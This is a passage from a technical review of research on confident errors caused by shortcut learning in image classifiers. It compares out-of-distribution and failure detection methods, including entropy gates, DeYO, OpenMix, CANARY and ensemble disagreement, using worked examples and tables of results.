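|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Stays the same | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rises | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The theorem assumes a relationship that a shortcut can break. The background-only model has a confidence of 0.9 on every example, so weighting leaves its error rate at 10%. The assumption can also hold for a whole dataset but fail among minority examples. Weighting then lowers the overall error rate but increases the relative influence of the most misleading minority examples.

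Self-training did help on recordings made at the same rainforest site on different dates. The detector found 46% of animal sounds, up from 30%, although the share of its detections that were correct fell from 78% to 71%. These figures do not separate the effect of confidence weighting from the rest of self-training. Xu and colleagues also note that self-training cannot recover sounds that the first detector systematically misses.

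### An entropy gate on Waterbirds

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tests a confidence-like gate on a known shortcut. In test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps updating on new, unlabelled images, usually by making its predictions more certain. To avoid learning from mistakes, many methods adapt only to images for which the model's prediction has low entropy.

In the worst group of Waterbirds images, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, so the assumption behind confidence weighting was false for this group. Adapting the model with an entropy gate also lowered its accuracy on this group. Heat maps suggested that the confident errors depended more on the background than confident correct predictions did.

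The paper explains this with a linear model. An image is "harmful" if adapting to it brings the average outputs for the two classes closer together. Suppose the cow-shape feature is on average 0.8 higher for cows than for camels in the test data, while the grass feature is 0.6 lower because the usual backgrounds are reversed. For an image that the model labels "cow", we multiply each feature by its difference and add the results. An image with a weak cow shape (0.2) and full grass (1) gives 0.2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.44. This is negative, so the image is harmful even if its entropy is low.

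The proposed method, DeYO, adds a second test. It destroys the object's shape, for example by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how much the predicted class's probability drops. A large drop means that the prediction depended on the shape. DeYO adapts only to images with low entropy and a large enough drop, giving more weight to those with lower entropy and larger drops.

In the earlier margin model, for example, the core feature contributes 0.70 and the shortcut contributes 1.72. Suppose shuffling removes only the core contribution, so every image then has a confidence of 0.85.

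| | Confidence before shuffling | Confidence after shuffling | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority example (right) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Minority example (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.85 | −0.11 |

Removing the object makes the wrong prediction more confident, because the object was evidence against that prediction. If the model used only the shortcut, removing the object would not change its confidence on either image, and DeYO would admit neither. On Waterbirds, DeYO improved worst-group accuracy over the unadapted model. On a coloured-digit dataset, it was the only method tested whose worst-group accuracy exceeded 50%, the level of random guessing. DeYO relies on prior knowledge that shape is the core feature, so it would be unsuitable for a task where the correct label depends on texture or colour.

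Another gate compares a model with its own earlier version. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) adapted a CIFAR-10 model to corrupted images for 50 rounds. The adapted model's confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 58.29%. Using the change in confidence since the start of adaptation raised the AUROC to 89.42%, because confidence tended to fall on wrong predictions. The paper attributes this fall to training signals from errors conflicting with the more numerous signals from correct predictions. Errors caused by a shortcut may not conflict with those signals. Learning to label a camel on grass as a cow strengthens the same background cue as learning from a real cow on grass, so confidence could rise for both.

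*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) maintains several different adapted models instead of relying on one. Making the models' gradients differ gave the best average accuracy of the diversification strategies tested, including on Waterbirds and coloured digits. However, average accuracy can hide poor results on minority examples.

### Misclassified examples as stand-ins for OOD inputs

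If errors and OOD inputs receive similar confidence, an engineer can use known errors to set an OOD threshold. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, tested this idea with a network that has a second output, c, for its confidence. During training, the network can obtain a "hint" by lowering c, which mixes the correct answer into its prediction:

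p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is the correct answer, with probability 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is the cross-entropy of p′ plus a penalty of −w log c for each hint. The loss is therefore lowest when c is high for examples the network would get right and low for those it would get wrong.

On CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor chose one threshold using real OOD images and another using misclassified images from held-out data. They measured detection error, the average of the share of in-distribution images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted.

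| Network | Threshold from OOD images | Threshold from misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The errors were a reasonable substitute for OOD images in this test. They gave a higher threshold in every case, so the detectors were more conservative. But a shortcut can remove the information this procedure needs. In the background-only model, correct and incorrect predictions both have a confidence of 0.9, so the detection error is 50% at every threshold. Held-out errors also provide little information about a cue that rarely misleads the model in the held-out data but often does after deployment.

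Hints also act as a gate during training. For a given p_y, the loss is lowest when c equals w / ((1 + w)(1 − p_y)), up to a maximum of 1. With w = 0.1, c is 0.91 for a majority example with p_y = 0.9 and 0.10 for a minority example with p_y = 0.1. The minority example's push on the prediction falls from 0.9 to about 0.01 because the hint already supplies most of the answer. DeVries and Taylor noticed that networks could rely on hints instead of learning difficult boundaries, so they gave hints only half the time. In this example, that would restore about half of the minority example's push.

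The calculation assumes that the network's features allow c to differ between the two examples. If the features describe only the background, a cow on grass and a camel on grass must have the same c. The method also needs misclassified training examples. When a network had fit all its training data, c began to fall on easy images, so DeVries and Taylor altered images heavily to keep some examples difficult.

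*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) instead trains a network to be less confident on a chosen set of uncertain examples. It reports that this method outperformed seven others at deciding which Waterbirds predictions to reject when the validation and test distributions differed.

### Adding counterexamples

A gate can only change the influence of examples that are already in the training data. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds outside images that belong to none of the classes. It motivates this with the example of a classifier that uses a suit as evidence for "adult". A picture of a suit without an adult could train it not to treat a suit as sufficient evidence.

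An older method, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to assign every class the same probability for outside images. OpenMix instead adds a "reject" class. It blends each outside image with a training image and divides the label in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% cat image and 30% outside image has the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". At test time, confidence is the highest probability among the original classes.

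The table gives FPR95 for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The OOD column is an average over six datasets.

| Training | Failure detection | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.15 | 40.83 |
| Outlier Exposure | 38.78 | 3.49 |
| OpenMix | 22.08 | 16.86 |

Outlier Exposure almost solved OOD detection but made failure detection worse, because it also lowered confidence on correct predictions. OpenMix improved both. On another network, OpenMix's reject class alone reduced the failure-detection FPR95 from 43.33 to 40.03, and adding blended images reduced it slightly further, to 39.63. Blending had a larger effect on AURC, which fell from 9.55 to 6.31 (×10⁻³), partly because the classifier became more accurate.

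OpenMix also did better than a method that trains an extra module to estimate p_y for new images. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 38.48 for OpenMix and 45.08 for the estimated p_y. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a module has few errors to learn from when the classifier fits its training data well.

The OpenMix experiments did not include a test on a known shortcut, and the suit is only an illustration. Most of the outside images came from a general collection, and even random noise improved failure detection. The benefit may therefore come from teaching the network to be uncertain in general rather than from contradicting particular cues.

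Background counterexamples can reduce a model's confidence in a class without removing the background's bias towards that class. Of the 1,000 images of cows and camels, 500 have grass, and these show 450 cows and 50 camels. Suppose we add 500 empty meadows and 500 empty deserts, all labelled "reject", without blending. For a picture with grass, a calibrated model that uses only the background now gives "cow" a probability of 0.45, "camel" 0.05 and "reject" 0.50. Its confidence in "cow" has halved, and it can now reduce its training loss by learning what an animal looks like. But on grass, "cow" is still nine times as likely as "camel", so the model can learn to recognise that an animal is present and still classify a camel on grass as a cow.

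## Finding confident errors after training

After training, a network's internal features or disagreement between several networks may reveal errors that confidence scores do not. Either can reveal a confident error only if the error differs from correct predictions in something other than confidence.

### Ordinary errors resemble unfamiliar inputs

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 OOD scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. It measured OOD detection separately for the in-distribution images that each network classified correctly and for those it misclassified. The table gives the AUROC of three scores.

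| Score | Correct against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| Gram | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The figure of 67.70% is low because most misclassified images get low confidence, as OOD images do. An OOD detector should accept misclassified images, since they are in-distribution, but a failure detector should reject them. Confidence detects failures fairly well (84.75%), which makes it worse at OOD detection.

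The AUROC for all in-distribution images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong predictions. At the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76%, confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2%.

Confident errors have the opposite effect and raise these figures. The five OOD pictures from the first section have confidences of 0.40, 0.58, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97. An ordinary error with a confidence of 0.60 scores higher than two of the five, which gives an AUROC of 0.4. A shortcut error with a confidence of 0.99 scores higher than all five, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. If all of a network's errors became confident, the 67.70% figure would rise, even though the errors would be harder to tell from correct predictions.

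The last column is therefore the most relevant to confident errors. An AUROC of 84.75% means that the wrong prediction has higher confidence than the correct one in roughly 15% of pairs. Krumpl and colleagues did not examine how many of these errors came from shortcuts.

The Gram score does not distinguish correct from misclassified images, so it finds errors no better than guessing. It is also unreliable at detecting spurious OOD inputs, since it accepted more than half of the empty scenes on Waterbirds.

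Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar division. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified images for both convolutional networks and transformers. The best OOD score depended on the network's features, such as how tightly they clustered by class. Measurements of this clustering alone were enough to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network.

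Training recipes also affect which score works. In the ResNet-50 study, the pairing of recipe and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. OOD detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of the largest logits, so in-distribution and OOD images overlap more.

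### How CANARY looks beyond confidence

The last layer of a classifier reduces a list of features to one confidence. In ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, the list has 768 numbers. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, for a given image, a small change in these features affects confidence only if it has a component along one particular direction, which differs from image to image. Small changes in the other 767 directions leave confidence almost the same.

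Feature directions that the logits ignore could help find confident errors. Suppose a network has two features, u and v, and its logits are u and −u. Every image with u = 2 then has a confidence of 0.98, whatever the value of v. If v is close to 0 for nearly all correctly classified cows, an image with v = 10 that the network labels "cow" is suspicious, even though its confidence is normal.

Some additional measurements add little because confidence already reflects much of the information in the features. Shin and Kim compared images either with the whole training set or only with the predicted class. Using only the predicted class raised the AUROC for failure detection by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

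Their detector, CANARY, needs no further training of the network:

1. It collects the features of all correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which these vary most (the principal components).
2. For a new image, it subtracts the average features and removes the part that lies along those 512 directions. The rest is the residual, which has 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16.
3. It measures the distance from this residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
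4. It converts the distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It also converts confidence to s_m, the share with a lower confidence.
5. It combines the two values into one score, in which w is the weight on confidence:

S = w × log s_m + (1 − w) × log s_r

Shin and Kim chose w for each network on ordinary validation images and kept it fixed for all later tests. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the five main networks, so confidence always had the larger weight.

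For example, suppose two images both have s_m = 0.6, but one has a typical residual (s_r = 0.5) and the other an unusual one (s_r = 0.02). With w = 0.8, their scores are −0.55 and −1.19. The unusual residual lowers the score as much as reducing s_m from 0.60 to 0.27 would. With w = 0.95, its effect is only as large as reducing s_m from 0.60 to 0.51.

CANARY compares each image with training images, whereas DCAC compares it with uncertain images from the test stream. CANARY can therefore still work when a shortcut makes the network confident about every input.

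### How much CANARY improves detection

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, 385 in total. For each network, 75 of the conditions were artificial corruptions of ImageNet pictures, such as blur or noise at different strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

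CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions when measured by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible for a classifier of the same accuracy. When measured by AUROC, it did so in 379 conditions, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The average gains were small.

| Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
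| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0088 means the detector correctly ranks 88 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The largest gain on a whole dataset was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

The count of 382 is good evidence that CANARY rarely does harm but weaker evidence that it is useful. The conditions are far from independent because 375 of them use corrupted versions of the same photographs. The method also stays close to plain confidence when w is high, so large losses are unlikely.

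CANARY helped more when the network's confidence was less reliable. Shin and Kim compared two ViT-B/16 networks that differed only in their fine-tuning. The average gain was 0.42 percentage points for the network with less reliable confidence and 0.08 for the other.

Comparing each image with its predicted class also mattered more on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, using the distance to the predicted class improved detection for every network. Using the distance to the whole training set helped less, and it made detection worse for ViT-B/16.

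The residual seems less important than the method's description suggests. When Shin and Kim varied the number of directions removed from none to 90% of the total, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. Most of CANARY's benefit must therefore come from the neighbours in the predicted class and how it combines them with confidence.

### When feature distance makes detection worse

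*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) also added a feature distance to confidence, but this made failure detection worse. The experiment used a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, combined confidence, entropy and the distance from an image's features to the average for the predicted class.

The table gives the AUROC for finding errors, and the number of errors left among the images that each score ranked as most reliable.

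| Score | AUROC | Errors in top 5,000 | Errors in top 8,000 | Errors in top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9230 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.8814 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance did the most harm among the predictions that the detector ranked as most reliable. The number of errors in the top half rose from 8 to 34, but the number in the top 90% barely changed. AUROC fell by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 from resampling the test images. Gogulapati trained the network only once, so the interval does not include variation between training runs.

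The worse ranking also reduced how many predictions the system could accept. Gogulapati chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with 95% statistical confidence. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images using entropy alone and 80.6% using the score that included distance. With 250 labelled images, it accepted 70.8% using entropy alone, and no threshold on the other score met the requirement.

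### Why the two results differ

One possible reason is that the two methods measure distance differently. An average can represent a varied class poorly, while CANARY's neighbours can follow the shape of the class. Gogulapati also computed each class average from only 86 to 98 correctly classified images. The distance had a rank correlation of about 0.39 with confidence, so it partly repeated the same information. That overlap alone could explain the lack of a gain, but it wouldn't explain a loss.

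The loss more likely came from how the logistic regression combined the scores. The regression is fitted to estimate each image's probability of error accurately, which does not guarantee that it ranks the images well. Confidence averaged 0.981 in the fitting data, with a standard deviation of 0.074, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Ordinary variation in distance can outweigh such a small difference and reorder the most confident predictions. Gogulapati suggests this explanation but did not test it.

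CANARY avoids the problem by using percentiles, which spread out the crowded high confidences, and by choosing w to maximise AUROC directly. Another comparison by Shin and Kim confirms that the combination rule matters. When they multiplied confidence by a different feature-based error score, following the rule that came with that score, AUROC fell by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points. With CANARY's rule, the same kind of score changed AUROC by between −2.7 and +0.35 points.

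Confidence also left less room for improvement in Gogulapati's experiment, where its AUROC was 0.923 on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.848 to 0.878 for Shin and Kim's main networks on clean ImageNet images. CANARY's gains shrink as confidence improves, so it might not have helped much on CIFAR-10 either. Adding a distance can hurt more than it helps, since a careful combination gained less than 0.01 on average and a poor one lost 0.04.

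### A camel on grass under CANARY

Neither study tested its method on a known shortcut. Gogulapati used only clean CIFAR-10 images. Shin and Kim's closest test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and against varied backgrounds. CANARY's gains there ranged from zero for ViT-B/16 to 0.017 for EfficientNet-B4. Several things change at once in ObjectNet, so the result does not show whether CANARY caught the errors that backgrounds caused.

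If a network confidently labeled a camel on grass "cow", CANARY would compare the camel's features with those of correctly classified cows. If the features contain some information about the animal's shape, even if it hardly affects the prediction, the camel may lie far from the cows, which would lower its score. If they describe only the background, the camel will look like any cow on grass, and CANARY will miss the error. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class.

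CANARY could also reject correct predictions on minority examples. Only 25 of the 500 cows in the training set stand on sand, so at least 75 of the 100 nearest neighbours of a new cow on sand must be cows on grass. If the features reflect the background, the distance to the 100th neighbour will be large, even though the prediction is correct. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so the same problem could affect any minority that makes up less than about 8% of a class.

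Comparing only against correctly classified images makes this worse, because it removes the minority examples that the network got wrong. SPROD, the prototype-based detector tested on Waterbirds, instead keeps misclassified training images and gives them their own averages. Nobody appears to have tried this in CANARY.

### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no new score can fully solve OOD detection with an ordinary classifier. They object that confidence measures only doubt about which label to choose. A similar objection applies to feature distance, which measures how unusual an input's features are rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution.

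They also ran a test similar to their thought experiment, in which a car-and-truck classifier confidently calls a dog a truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score, which had performed almost perfectly on the non-spurious Waterbirds task, separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

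To measure how much information the features contain, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images. A real detector could not be trained this way because the OOD images are not available in advance. Even this "oracle" could not completely separate the two groups on difficult datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for methods that use these features.

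"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer of features. A nonlinear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate more of the images. But if a network's features describe only the background, neither change could distinguish a camel on grass from a cow on grass.

Detectors also fail to use all the available information. The Mahalanobis score takes every feature into account, including many that are irrelevant to the OOD images being tested. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the OOD images to select the best principal components, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer would need to know in advance what kind of OOD input to expect.

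### The limits of common remedies

Li, Lu and colleagues found that hybrid OOD scores, which combine features with logits, did not consistently beat the Mahalanobis score or confidence alone. Adding the two helped some networks detect pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on other datasets. A hybrid also can't recover information that is missing from the features, because the logits are computed from those same features.

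Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but reduced accuracy on known classes. When the pictures came from a shifted distribution, accuracy fell by more than 10%. A network trained to give low confidence to unusual pictures may also give low confidence to an unusual picture of a known class, such as a cow.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which model is correct. This uncertainty normally shrinks as the training data grow and would disappear with unlimited data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a Bayesian last layer on three classes and found that its OOD detection got worse as they added training data.

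Larger networks trained on more data learn more useful features, but progress was slow on OOD images that resembled ImageNet. Even the largest network tested, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of over 5%. The best existing detector performed well below the oracle.

A generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data detects the OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.86, because it gives low probability to large negative numbers as well as large positive ones. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar data very badly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks lower numbers as more familiar.

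All these tests concern inputs from outside the training distribution. The camel on grass is a rare but genuine member of that distribution, so it would be accepted even by a detector that perfectly identified which inputs come from outside it, as Li, Lu and colleagues want detectors to do. A separate test has to determine whether the label is right.

### Separate scores for familiarity and correctness

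The joint evaluation by Li, Sha and colleagues is the best practical answer to this argument, though it was not written as a reply. It uses separate scores for familiarity and correctness, so neither score has to measure both, and an imperfect score may still be useful.

In a stricter test than the one described earlier, thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied to new CIFAR-100 images with MNIST digits as the OOD data. The OOD score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a score from the logits. The table gives F1 scores.

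| Thresholds and test data | Confidence only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and tested on validation data | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Chosen on validation data, tested on new data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Chosen and tested on new data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still worked better than using one when the thresholds came from different data, so fitting the thresholds to the evaluation data does not fully explain the advantage. However, the gain over ReAct alone was only 1.1 points. Using the validation thresholds instead of the best ones for the new data lowered performance by 5.9 points, so the choice of thresholds is a bigger problem than the number of scores. The test covered only one pair of OOD datasets.

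Better training had a larger effect than a second score. Li, Sha and colleagues combined stronger image augmentation with other changes in a training recipe called SURE+. With confidence as the only score, F1 on CIFAR-100 rose from 67.4 to 70.7 for OOD inputs that resembled the training data, and from 57.0 to 61.4 for very different ones. Some of this increase came from better classification, since accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

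Using two scores does not solve the problem of confident shortcut errors. A camel on grass should pass the first test because it is in-distribution, and it will also pass the second if the network confidently labels it "cow". A sheep in a meadow should fail the first test, but it may pass because it resembles the training images, and a second score added little for such inputs.

### When the members of an ensemble disagree

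Comparing several networks could provide information that is missing from any one of them. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied how shortcuts affect disagreement in ensembles of three small networks. They divided the uncertainty of an ensemble into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. Its first part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the rest measures their disagreement. The table gives examples for three classes, with every value scaled to between 0 and 1.

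| Predictions of the three members | Total | Members' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certain, each of a different class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All give each class a probability of one third | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two certain of one class, one certain of another | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wimmer and colleagues grouped the handwritten digits 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 into three classes and assigned them the colours red, green and blue. In different versions of the training set, 50%, 95% or 100% of the images had their class's colour and the rest stayed black and white. The OOD test images were uncoloured zeros, which were absent from the training data.

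When at least 95% of the training images had colour, each member was usually almost certain of its prediction, but disagreement was close to the maximum because the members predicted different classes. After training without colour, both the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement varied widely between images. These results cover only the 20% of test predictions with the lowest confidence, so they may overstate the disagreement on zeros in general.

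The members probably disagreed because the uncoloured zeros lacked the colour shortcut. Networks that had learned to rely on it each responded differently to its absence. This would make disagreement a useful warning when a familiar cue is missing.

A misleading cue should have the opposite effect. If a picture shows a blue 2, every network that relies on colour will confidently assign it to the class of 7–9. Their disagreement will be zero, as in the last row of the table, and the ensemble will be as confident as its members. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks can all learn the same shortcut, but they did not test digits in the wrong colour. Ensembles failed on MNIST-CIFAR, where every network used only the digit, which suggests that networks do learn the same shortcut.

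Disagreement also varied with the type of shortcut and the length of training. A single coloured pixel caused less disagreement than colouring the whole image. When all the training images had the pixel, the ensemble members began to agree again later in training. Low disagreement is therefore not evidence that the networks have stopped using a shortcut. An ensemble trained with colour in every image was 41% accurate on uncoloured digits from the three known classes, compared with 97% for one trained without colour.

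These results also limit the argument that ensembles become less useful as data accumulate. That argument assumes that more data will single out one correct model. If colour matches the label in every training image, more images of the same kind cannot show whether colour or shape is the right feature. Ensemble members that have learned different rules can keep disagreeing however many such images they are trained on.

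An ensemble can flag a misleading shortcut only if at least one member does not rely on it. If one of the three networks recognised the blue 2 by its shape while the other two relied on colour, disagreement would be 0.58, although the majority would still choose the wrong class. Wimmer and colleagues cite methods that train networks to differ, but the members of their own ensembles differed only through random variation in training.
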